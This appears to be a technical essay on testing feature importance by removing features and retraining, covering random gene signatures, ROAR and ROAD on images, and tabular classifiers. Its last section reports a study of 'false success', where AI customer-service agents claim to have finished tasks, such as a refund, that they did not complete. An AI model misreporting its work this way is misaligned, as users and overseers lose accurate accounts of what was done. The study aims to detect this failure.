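Liu and colleagues also argue that a random signature that succeeds in one cohort will fail in others. They retested the signature from defeated mice, which had a hazard ratio of 2.4 in the original 295 patients, and got values of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1. But they retested it only on patients with HER2-positive tumors, which make up about a fifth of breast cancers. Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts survival mostly in tumors with estrogen receptors, so the retest is weak evidence about breast cancer patients in general. In the second cohort that Venet and colleagues examined, which was not limited to one subtype, about half of the database gene sets still predicted survival.

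Testing in independent cohorts eliminates many random gene sets that predict outcome by luck. Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, generated over 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted survival in each of three independent cohorts, and none did in a fourth, where the researchers' own signature also failed. But a common cause present in every cohort will help random genes predict outcome in all of them, so a signature needs both validation in new patients and the random-set test.

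The random-set test is especially useful when only one cohort is available. Starmans and colleagues examined two signatures of oxygen shortage in tumors. In one cohort, both predicted survival by the ordinary test but did no better than random genes. Neither predicted survival in two other cohorts. Liu and colleagues also recommend the random-set test, alongside validation in several cohorts. Their own 17-gene signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd against 1,000 random signatures in three analyses.

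A third response uses the successful random signatures as a source of information. Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, generated 48,000 random signatures, kept the 937 that predicted survival best, and counted how often each gene appeared in them. They then spread these counts through a network of interacting proteins and arrived at 840 genes. They present their work partly as a rebuttal, because most of the published signatures were significant when they shuffled the patients' outcomes, but this is a version of the label test, and Venet and colleagues had already confirmed that most of the signatures predict survival. The 840 genes were rich in cell-cycle genes, which supports the original explanation.

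Maghsoudi, Aghdam and Eslahchi (2023) extended this idea in *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers*. They use 50 random genes that predict survival to split the patients into two groups, then replace those genes with the 50 that differ most between the groups. They repeat this until the set stops changing. In breast cancer, 6,000 random starting sets led to only 295 genes. Adjusting the data for the highest-scoring tenth of these reduced the share of random sets that predict survival from 21 to 5 percent, while adjusting for the proliferation index reduced it only to 18 percent. Their gene sets also worked better than the index in 14 of 17 cancers.

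This is a good way to locate the shared signal when nobody knows what it is. Maghsoudi and colleagues call the genes "truly causal", but their evidence is that random sets lose their association with survival after the adjustment. That would also happen if the genes only tracked the shared signal, as the 131 proliferation genes did in the original study.

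## Removing pixels from ImageNet and retraining

Researchers who tested gene signatures wanted to know which genes carry information about survival, but those who study image classifiers usually want to know which pixels one particular trained network relies on. The direct way to find out is to mask (overwrite) the top-ranked pixels and check how quickly that network's accuracy falls.

Images with most of their pixels blanked out are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ordinary photographs, meaning that they differ from its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 percent of clean test images correctly. Overwriting a random 90 percent of the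 pixels in each test image reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, not far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Networks trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. So about 63 of the 76 points were lost because the original network had not been trained on such images, and only 13 because of the missing information.

A random-order baseline does not fully correct a masking curve, because some masking patterns make an image less like the training data than others do. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) deleted random square patches from ImageNet photographs without retraining the network. For the same total area, small patches lowered its confidence faster than large ones. A ranking that scatters its top pixels across the image can therefore look better than one that groups them, even if neither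 identifies pixels that matter to the prediction.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the network at every point of the curve. They call the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For every training and test image, score the importance of each pixel to that network's output.
3. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average value of each color channel.
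4. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images, and test it on the altered test images.
5. Repeat step 4 five times and average the accuracies.

This is a removal curve with retraining, so a better ranking should produce a lower curve. The vertical axis shows accuracy, which here equals F1 computed from the pooled true positives, false positives and false negatives of all the categories.

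ROAR has two controls: a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. Neither uses the network, so a method meant to describe the network should beat both. The full experiment covered ImageNet and two smaller collections, Food-101 and Birdsnap, and also included a version that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. This took 540 altered datasets with five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs in total.

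### Which rankings beat random pixels

Most of the tested methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output for a class changes as a pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop stops negative signals from passing back through parts of the network during the gradient calculation. SmoothGrad averages the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

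The ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Sobel edges | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
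| VarGrad on gradients | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet when half or more of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every removal level on every dataset, but their results include small exceptions, such as Guided Backprop at 10 percent removal. Plain SmoothGrad did not help, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets.

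The last column is one point on a feature-addition curve, and it ranks the methods very differently. Guided Backprop is best, and VarGrad is 10 points worse than random. This is probably because VarGrad's top pixels cluster on part of the object, while a random tenth is spread over the whole picture. With 30 percent of the pixels kept, VarGrad beat random by 3 points. Hooker and colleagues concluded that keeping pixels separates the methods poorly and that removing them is the harder test. But the best and worst methods differ by 18 points, which is not negligible, and the disagreement between the two curves needs an explanation.

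The results for Integrated Gradients are the strangest, because both ends of its ranking were more useful for training than a random sample of pixels. A network trained on the bottom tenth, which is what remains after removing the top 90 percent, scored 68.2. A network trained on the top tenth scored 70.4, and one trained on a random tenth scored about 63.6. On Birdsnap, a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 65.4 with its top tenth and 64.5 with its bottom tenth, compared with about 38 for a random tenth and 66.7 for whole images.

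*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the sign of the scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the class, so the strongest counterevidence ranks last. In a handwritten 7, for example, the strokes that also form a 1 can count against "7". When ROAR removes the top pixels, a shape like a 1 remains, and a new network can learn to classify that shape as a 7. On handwritten digits, the retrained networks scored 99.0 percent with the top tenth of pixels from Integrated Gradients, 97.0 with the bottom tenth and 78.6 with a random tenth.

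If sign is the cause, ranking by absolute size should help, since it moves the counterevidence to the top. Hooker and colleagues had already squared the scores, which gives the same ranking, and the three basic methods then did slightly better than random. So sign explains why these methods fell below random, but not the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Cai and colleagues also object that the original comparison between removing pixels and keeping them mixed signed and squared rankings, which made removal look better at distinguishing methods than it is.

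### The 16-feature test

To show that retraining gives the right answer when the truth is known, Hooker and colleagues built a small artificial dataset. Each example has 16 features, collected in a vector x:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is positive when the hidden number z is above zero. Only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four features contain z. η is noise that all features share, scaled for each feature by d, and ε is separate noise for each feature. All the random numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

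They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12, or 75 percent of the features, were gone. When they masked features instead, accuracy fell quickly from the start. They concluded that masking had made a completely wrong ranking look right, and that retraining had shown it was wrong.

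That conclusion depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. The 12 features contain no information about z, but they reveal the shared noise η, which is much larger than the signal. A good linear model uses them to subtract this noise from the four informative features, which is a case of synergy. Suppose the four nonzero entries of a are all 1, the first four entries of d are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the other 12 are each 1 or −1. The best linear model then has an accuracy of 85 percent. Retraining on only the four informative features gives 83 percent, because the new model can cancel most of the noise by combining them. Masking the 12 in the original model gives 58 percent.

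The masking curve correctly shows that the original model relies on the 12 features. The retrained curve shows that a model trained without them can predict the label almost as well. The toy test demonstrates that the two curves measure different things, but it does not show that masking measures reliance incorrectly.

### Irrelevant or replaceable

Because ROAR tests a new network at every point, a flat stretch may mean either that the original network didn't use the removed pixels or that it did and the new network uses others in their place. Neighboring pixels are good substitutes for one another. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89.

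Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the method. If accuracy drops, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it does not drop, the pixels were either useless to that network, in which case ROAR's result is correct, or redundant. They expect redundancy to show up further along the curve, as a sharp fall once the last pixels carrying the same information are removed.

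The five-feature example shows where the argument about redundancy fails. Suppose the fitted model uses only A1 and ignores its exact copy, A2. A ranking of A1, B, C, N, A2 describes that model correctly, since the last four features all have zero reliance. The removal curve with retraining is:

| Features removed | F1 with this ranking | F1 with an average random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 | 0.901 |
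| 2 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.760 |

A lower curve is supposed to mean a better ranking, so the correct ranking looks worse than random at every point. The curve falls sharply when A2 is removed, which shows that some feature had a substitute. But the order A2, B, C, N, A1 gives the same curve, even though A1, the only feature the model uses, comes last.

Hooker and colleagues accept that this can happen with decision stumps, which ignore some of their inputs. They say a random ranking can then appear to beat the best possible one unless the analyst recomputes the ranking after each retraining. They consider ROAR valid for neural networks because every input can contribute to a network's prediction. But an input that can contribute may still have almost no influence. Cai and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee that a network will use every informative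 feature, or use each one in proportion to its value. Wang and Wang likewise say that ROAR explains a dataset and a family of models rather than the specific model of interest.

### Labels in the shape of the mask

Retraining also creates a problem that masking does not have. ROAR ranks the pixels separately for each image, so the pattern of removed pixels differs between images and can itself reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good ranking puts the object's pixels first, so ROAR blanks them out. A new network can then get every answer right based on which side is blank, so the good ranking gets a bad score.

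They break the information in the altered image x′ about the class C into three parts, where M is the pattern of removed pixels and I stands for mutual information:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the pattern is known, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the pattern itself. The last is the part of the pattern's information that a network cannot get from the altered image. If the filler is a single fixed color, a network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so the last term is close to zero and the pattern's information counts in full.

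To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white images of the patterns, with none of the original pixel values. With one of the ranking methods, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. The patterns can reveal the class because the ranking comes from a network given the whole image, and its scores depend on the class being explained. The leak may also account for some of the Birdsnap results, where both the top and the bottom tenth of the pixels gave nearly the same accuracy as whole images.

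The size of the leak varies by method. After ROAR removed the 90 percent of ImageNet pixels that VarGrad ranked highest, the retrained networks could use both the remaining pixels and the pattern of removed ones, but they reached only 10 percent accuracy. Because the leak affects some rankings more than others, it distorts the comparison between them. The gene and tweet experiments in earlier sections avoid this problem because they drop the same features from every example, and a pattern that never changes cannot carry information about the label.

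As a remedy, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. Direct neighbors get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, they solve a system of linear equations to get all the values at once. This makes the removed pixels much harder to spot.

Rong and colleagues then checked whether eight ranking methods came out in the same order when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were. With a fixed filler and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.01, meaning no agreement. With the new filler it was 0.61. The new filler also gave similar results with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal directions, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed filler. They concluded that retraining is unnecessary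 with their filler. Their method without retraining, called ROAD, took 33 seconds per ranking method, while ROAR took 3,903.

Agreement between the tests is reassuring but does not prove that either is correct. Replacing a pixel with an average of its neighbors partly restores the pixel that the analyst meant to remove.

### Smooth masks score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise an objection that applies to both ROAR and ROAD. It starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Suppose someone blurs an importance map without looking at the image or the network. Let A be the original map, Ã the blurred one, X the image, and Z the network together with the method that produced the map. Then:

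I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring the map adds no information about the network. If it still improves the ROAR score, the score doesn't measure only how much of that information the map contains.

They prove that this can happen using an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the color of the first pixel. If a method ranks the second pixel higher, ROAR removes that pixel, and a new classifier gets every label right from the first pixel. If a rule then replaces every map with the same one, with the first pixel on top, ROAR removes the first pixel, and the new classifier does no better than chance. The score is now as good as it can be, though the map no longer depends on the network. The proof shows only that the problem is possible, because the rule happens to favor the informative pixel and the opposite rule would have made the score worse.

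Song and colleagues tested how often this occurs in practice by applying two simple filters to nine kinds of importance map on three image datasets, with 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels removed. One filter was a Gaussian blur, and the other replaced each score with the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighborhood. Retrained accuracy fell, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons with the blur and 74 with the other filter. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent, but the direction is very consistent.

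Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information, but it gives a better estimate than any one of them. If the raw scores are noisy, a blurred map may likewise rank the pixels more accurately, which would justify part of its better score.

That explanation cannot account for another result from the same paper, which involves no importance scores at all. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, and retrained:

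| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle contains no information about the network, yet removing it lowers accuracy by up to 57 points more than removing random pixels. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, but a large gap can hide the whole bird. This undermines the first part of the defence of ROAR, that a drop in accuracy very likely means the original network used the removed pixels.

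It also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of their lead over random pixels may therefore come from the shape of the removed area. A fairer control would remove random patches with the same size and smoothness as the mask being tested. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a mask's total variation, a measure of how often neighboring pixels differ, alongside its ROAR score. Across the methods they compared, total variation alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the differences in retrained accuracy.

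The test with random patches of different sizes showed that masking without retraining has the opposite bias. Removing scattered pixels damages a fixed network more than removing solid patches does, while the reverse is true for a retrained network. This may be part of why the two tests often disagree about the same ranking.

### Partial retraining

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) try to make masked images familiar to the network without replacing it. They fine-tune it once, on training images of which half have one random patch missing. They choose the patch without regard to the image or its label, so its position cannot leak the label. They then use this one fine-tuned network to compare all the ranking methods. For each test image, they delete one patch at a time, record how far the network's output for the correct class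 falls, and check whether the ranking orders the patches by the size of that drop.

Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images only from 76.1 to 76.9 percent. On images missing the patch whose removal hurt most, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0 percent, so a good part of the damage from removing even one patch came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images. The test cannot rank pixels within a patch, and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for it takes about seven hours. Deleting one patch at a time also hides redundancy, as removing one feature at a time did in the five-feature example. Hesse and colleagues found that signed scores often did better than absolute ones, whereas in ROAR, squaring the scores, which removes their sign, improved results. Whether the sign is useful therefore seems to depend on the test.

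Cai and colleagues freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layer, which turns the internal representation into a class. They keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. With the top tenth of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.5 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for random pixels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31.6 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for random pixels.

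This is closer to a test of the original network, since most of its layers stay the same. But keeping pixels still lets the mask leak the label, and a leak now raises a ranking's score instead of lowering it. The evidence for the method is also somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to come first, and when it did, they counted that as evidence for the test. When Integrated Gradients did no better than random on a newer kind of network, they looked for the fault in Integrated Gradients and not in the test. They may be right, but it is hard to validate such a test without knowing the true ranking.

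### Rankings fitted to the curve

Researchers who judge rankings by a curve can also search for the ranking that gives the best curve. Wang and Wang did this for masking without retraining. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and searched for the best order to delete them by repeatedly swapping two patches, usually keeping the swap if it improved the score. The score was the network's total confidence over all the deletion steps when the least important patches went first, minus the total when the most important went first. On a ResNet-18, their search scored 31.7, while the best of eight standard methods scored 16.2.

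By this metric, the searched order is a much better explanation. Whether it is better in any other sense depends on how one sets up the search. When Wang and Wang searched only for the order that makes confidence fall fastest, deleting the lowest-ranked patches first also made confidence fall quickly, so those patches were not unimportant. The search had found deletions that confuse the network, and smaller patches made this worse. Wang and Wang therefore recommend using large patches, and either deleting the least important first or combining both directions.

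Møller and colleagues trained a neural network to rank pixels so that the rankings do well on the insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses this second network to score every pixel. In each training step, they draw a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring pixels, and overwrite the rest. They then adjust the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in the class it originally predicted. Because k varies, this improves the whole curve instead of a single point. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, since each pixel is either kept or overwritten, so they add random noise to the scores before sorting and use a smooth approximation to compute a gradient.

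They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Their score, which they call faithfulness, is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. For comparison, RISE is an older method that blanks out random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
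| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM scored highest of the nine methods on three of the classifiers, but came fifth on VGG16. Its average score was 0.494. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does worse than other methods because it predicts a ranking in one step, whereas most of the others work on each new image individually.

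A high score here mostly shows that the training succeeded. Training and scoring used the same measure, although the test photographs were new, so this is not selection leakage in the usual sense. Scoring filled the missing pixels with either zeros or a blurred image, which were also two of the three fillers used in training. Ra-NEM's lead also depends on the filler. On ConvNeXt, it was 0.20 ahead of RISE with zeros and 0.06 ahead with a blurred image.

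Evidence from outside the training objective is more informative, and some of it favors Ra-NEM. Trained with only random noise as the filler, Ra-NEM scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 when trained with all three fillers. The scoring never used noise, so Ra-NEM has not just learned to exploit particular fillers. Its rankings changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, as they should if they describe the classifier and not just the objects in the photograph. Ra-NEM also needed to blank out only 17 percent of an image on average to change a ResNet-50's prediction, while RISE needed 24 percent. This last test is not fully independent of the training objective, because it too masks pixels with zeros in a fixed network. A method that had learned to create strange inputs that the network misclassifies would also do well on it.

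## Sky survey, network and AI agent classifiers with features removed

Classifiers for tabular data usually take much less compute to retrain than image networks. Four studies from 2026 removed features from such classifiers, and their results are relevant to three properties that are easy to confuse.

A set of features is sufficient if a classifier trained on that set alone does about as well as one trained on all the features. A feature is necessary if a classifier trained on all the others does noticeably worse. Reliance is a property of one fitted model, and training a new model cannot measure it. Let v(S) be the expected score after training on the set S, F the set of all features, and ε a loss small enough to ignore. Then:

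- S is sufficient if v(S) ≥ v(F) − ε.
- Feature j is necessary if v(F without j) < v(F) − ε.

When the model is retrained for each feature set, a feature-addition curve tests whether the top k features are sufficient, and a removal curve tests whether they are necessary as a group. If extra features never reduce performance, every sufficient set includes all the necessary features, but a set can be sufficient even when no single feature in it is necessary. In the five-feature example, A1 alone is sufficient for any ε of 0.002 or more, but it is not necessary because A2 can replace it.

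### Galaxies, quasars and stars

In *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, Sadeghi and Karami (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish galaxies, stars and quasars (very bright centers of distant galaxies). They split 3.65 million objects from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing, with the same class proportions in each part. They measured performance with macro F1.

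Eleven of their 25 features are raw measurements: brightness in nine wavelength bands, apparent radius, and redshift, which measures how far an object's light has shifted toward longer wavelengths. They computed the other 14 from these, and most are colors, meaning differences in brightness between two bands.

They ranked the features on the training set with four methods: tree impurity, mutual information, SHAP, and an F-statistic that compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. They then took the top 12 and top six features from each of three rankings: SHAP alone, the average of all four methods, and the average of the three methods other than SHAP. A random forest did best on the validation set in every case.

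The sets of 12 features scored between 0.9827 and 0.9834 on the test data, and all 25 features scored 0.9830. Sadeghi and Karami treat differences below about 0.003 as only indicative, because their confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs and between splits. Twelve features are therefore enough, but this only weakly supports the ranking, because the 11 raw measurements also scored 0.9830 and share only redshift and radius with the top 12 of the four-method ranking. Sadeghi and Karami did not test a random-order baseline, so other sets that include redshift might do just as well.

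Redshift shows the largest difference between the effect of shuffling a feature and the effect of retraining without it. When Sadeghi and Karami shuffled redshift among the test objects, the fitted model's macro F1 fell by 0.531, to about 0.45. A model trained without redshift scored only 0.029 lower than the original. The original model relies heavily on redshift, but a new model can get most of the same information from the colors, one of which has a rank correlation of 0.89 with redshift among galaxies.

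Whether redshift counts as necessary depends on ε. The loss of 0.029 more than doubles the gap to a perfect score, from 0.017 to 0.046.

The high score with redshift also depends partly on a shortcut. The survey recorded very few galaxies with redshifts above 1, so the model learned to classify objects at those redshifts as quasars. Between redshifts 1.5 and 2, it recognized 1.6 percent of the galaxies, while the model without redshift recognized 68 percent. This barely affects macro F1, because only 306 of the 378,084 test galaxies are in that range. Data from a different survey included 2,070 galaxies in the same range, and a ten-feature model with redshift misclassified all of them as quasars.

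A feature can raise the score through its missing values. Sadeghi and Karami added redshift estimates from an outside catalog that contains almost only galaxies. When they used a placeholder for objects missing from the catalog, macro F1 rose from 0.956 to 0.986, because having an estimate identified an object as a galaxy. When they instead filled the gaps with random draws from the galaxies' estimates, F1 rose only to 0.962. On a feature-addition curve, the version with the placeholder would have looked like a very informative feature.

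### Why the ranking changes without redshift

Without redshift, the remaining 24 features scored 0.9551. The sets of 12 did nearly as well after losing redshift, at 0.9526 to 0.9531, but the sets of six dropped to between 0.9001 and 0.9147. Sadeghi and Karami then ranked the features again with redshift excluded from the start, and selected new sets:

| Ranking | Top six, with redshift | Same set minus redshift | New selection without redshift |
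|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.9787 | 0.9001 | 0.9503 |
| Four methods | 0.9783 | 0.9147 | 0.9382 |
| Three methods (no SHAP) | 0.9756 | 0.9048 | 0.9228 |

With the new SHAP selection, a handful of features gave an F1 within 0.005 of the score with all 24. An analyst who had only removed redshift from the old ranking would have concluded that many more features were needed. Part of the improvement may come from set size if the new sets replaced redshift with another feature, since they would then have one more feature than the old sets without redshift.

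The old ranking fails because some importance scores depend on which other features the model has. SHAP measures what a feature contributes to a particular fitted model. A color that mostly duplicates redshift contributes little if the model already has redshift, but becomes useful once redshift is removed. Mutual information and the F-statistic score each feature separately, so removing redshift cannot change how they rank the rest. This fits the results, since re-selection helped the SHAP ranking most (by 0.050) and the three-method ranking least (by 0.018).

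The importance of a group of features can depend on which other features the model has. When Sadeghi and Karami shuffled three measures of apparent size together, macro F1 fell by 0.002 in the model with redshift and by 0.142 in the model without it. Stars have redshifts close to zero, so a model with redshift can tell them from galaxies with little use of size.

Duplicate features near the top of the list made the old sets worse. The top six of the four-method ranking include the logarithm of the radius and a "compactness" feature, essentially one divided by the radius. A decision tree can make exactly the same splits with either, so removing redshift left this set with effectively four features rather than five.

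How much removing a feature lowers F1 also depends on which other features remain. The infrared color W1−W2 ranked third in the four-method list, yet removing it from a 12-feature set lowered macro F1 by only 0.0002, compared with 0.0024 for a six-feature set. The larger set had another color that uses the W2 band, which could partly replace W1−W2.

### A dominant feature that XGBoost could replace

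Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found a more extreme case in a detector of attacks on internet-connected devices. The data describe network traffic with 39 features. More than half of the usable records were exact duplicates, so Tolay kept one copy of each and split the remaining 20.6 million records 70/15/15, with no identical records in different parts. The metric was F1 for the attack class.

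One of the learners was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its built-in importance score was heavily concentrated on a single feature called Number. Tolay removed Number and retrained:

| Learner | Test set | F1 with 39 features | F1 without Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Natural class balance | 0.985597 | 0.985574 |
| XGBoost | Half attacks | 0.983653 | 0.983625 |
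| Decision tree | Natural class balance | 0.985424 | 0.984974 |
| Decision tree | Half attacks | 0.981056 | 0.981313 |

The first row alone is weak evidence, because attacks make up 94.7 percent of that test set and labeling everything an attack already gives an F1 of 0.973. The second row is more convincing, because the same strategy gives only 0.667 there and XGBoost's loss is still just 0.00003. On the natural test set, the loss is roughly 130 extra errors in three million predictions, on top of about 83,000, and a different random seed could easily change the count by that much.

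So the detector doesn't need Number, although Number alone is nearly sufficient. Tolay reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.939 for it, which means that at the best cutoff, the shares of the two classes falling below it differ by 93.9 percentage points. Labeling every record above that cutoff an attack would therefore give an accuracy and an F1 of about 0.97 on balanced data. A feature-addition curve starting with Number would begin near 0.97 and end at 0.984, and a reader would probably conclude that the detector depends on Number, even though a detector without it performs equally well.

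The other features can stand in for Number because six of them also separate the classes strongly, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics between 0.735 and 0.861.

Tolay concludes that XGBoost's performance does not materially depend on Number alone. This is well supported as a claim about the learner, but the original 39-feature model may still have relied heavily on Number, as its built-in importance suggests. Shuffling Number in that model would have tested this, but Tolay retrained the model without Number instead.

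Removing Number may not have removed a shortcut either. Number's median was 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. These round values look more like a setting used in preparing the data than a property of attacks, although Tolay considers the evidence for leakage inconclusive. If they do come from such a setting, other features computed from the same records could also reflect it, and the retrained model could still use them.

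### Twenty-five of 245 features, and one that matters

A curve can also plateau even when one feature seems hard to replace. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* examines groups of language models that solve problems by exchanging messages. The researchers used 44,780 answers and 245 features to predict whether a group's final answer was correct. Most of the features measure a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text (its entropy) at different stages of the exchange.

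They ranked the features by recursive elimination with a random forest and used five-fold cross-validation. F1 was 88.92 percent with 25 features and 88.13 percent with all 245. Yet when they removed single features from the full set, one removal lowered F1 by 1.42 points. That feature was the length, in tokens (words or pieces of words), of the answer that one model gives when working alone.

The plateau is consistent with answer length being necessary. It means that the other 220 features add nothing to the 25, but individual features among the 25 may still be irreplaceable. If answer length is necessary, it is most likely one of the 25.

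The slight rise from 245 features to 25 may come from how a random forest chooses its splits. At each split, it usually considers a random subset of about √n of its n features. Each feature is therefore considered at about one split in 16 when there are 245 features, and at one in five when there are 25. Including many weak features means that the strong ones are considered less often. XGBoost, which by default considers every feature at each split, reached 89.16 percent with all 245 features, more than the random forest reached with its best 25.

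The differences of 0.79 and 1.42 points could be noise, since the paper reports only that the standard deviation across folds stayed below 2 points. But the average over five folds varies less than a single fold does, so 2 points is a loose bound. If the 44,780 answers were independent, a score near 88 percent would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, and both differences would probably be real.

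But the answers are not independent, because five language models in up to five arrangements answered the same questions, which implies roughly 1,800 distinct questions. If the effective sample size is the number of questions, the standard error is closer to 0.8 points, though comparing two classifiers on the same answers cancels some of that error. The folds preserved the class proportions, but the paper does not mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same fold. A classifier may therefore have seen other answers to its test questions during training.

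The 88.92 is also the highest point on its curve, and the 1.42 comes from the single-feature removal that lowered accuracy most. If 245 removals had no real effect and each measured loss had a random error of 0.5 points, the largest measured loss would typically be about 1.4 points. The second-largest loss, 1.25 points, also came from removing a measure of answer length, which suggests that the effect is at least partly real. Repeating the removals with several random seeds, and with folds that keep each question together, would show how large the effect is.

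Removing features one at a time also failed to reveal the most important group. Four features record how the model did when working alone, including whether its answer was correct. In a separate test with boosted trees, adding these four raised accuracy from 74.5 to 81.2 percent for one family of language models and from 80.7 to 91.6 percent for another. No single removal from the full set lowered accuracy by more than 1.63 points, probably because the four overlap. Ranking features by single removals alone would have put answer length first. Computing whether the model was correct requires already knowing the right answer, so a high F1 obtained with these features is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work in practice.

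### Thirty phrases and the labels they helped to define

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, removed features for another reason, to check that a classifier had not just relearned the rule that produced its labels. The classifier detects "false success", where an AI agent says it has completed a task but has not. For example, a customer service agent may report a refund that does not appear in the database.

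The main dataset has 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones from simulated customer service. Advani counted a failed task as a false success if the agent's closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and did not admit failure. The detector was an XGBoost model whose features were the words and two-word phrases in the closing message. Its AUROC was 0.940 with a random 70/15/15 split, and 0.939 after Advani removed 30 features and retrained it.

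The paper's main text calls these 30 features trigger words from the labeling rule, while an appendix calls them the top features by gain, a measure of how much a feature's splits improve the trees. The two descriptions fit nearly the same list, since the published list is ordered by gain and all but a few of its entries are pieces of the labeling phrases, such as "all set", "refund of" and "i cannot". Exceptions include "let me" and "you for".

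The table has errors, though. "Has been" appears twice, and the 30 importances add up to 0.50, while the text says they account for 22 percent of the total.

The test can't establish Advani's conclusion that the detector uses more than the labeling vocabulary, because the features overlap by design. Removing the single-word feature "successfully" leaves phrases such as "successfully updated", which the new detector can use. The test removes only 30 of a possible 30,000 features, so close substitutes for most of them are likely to remain.

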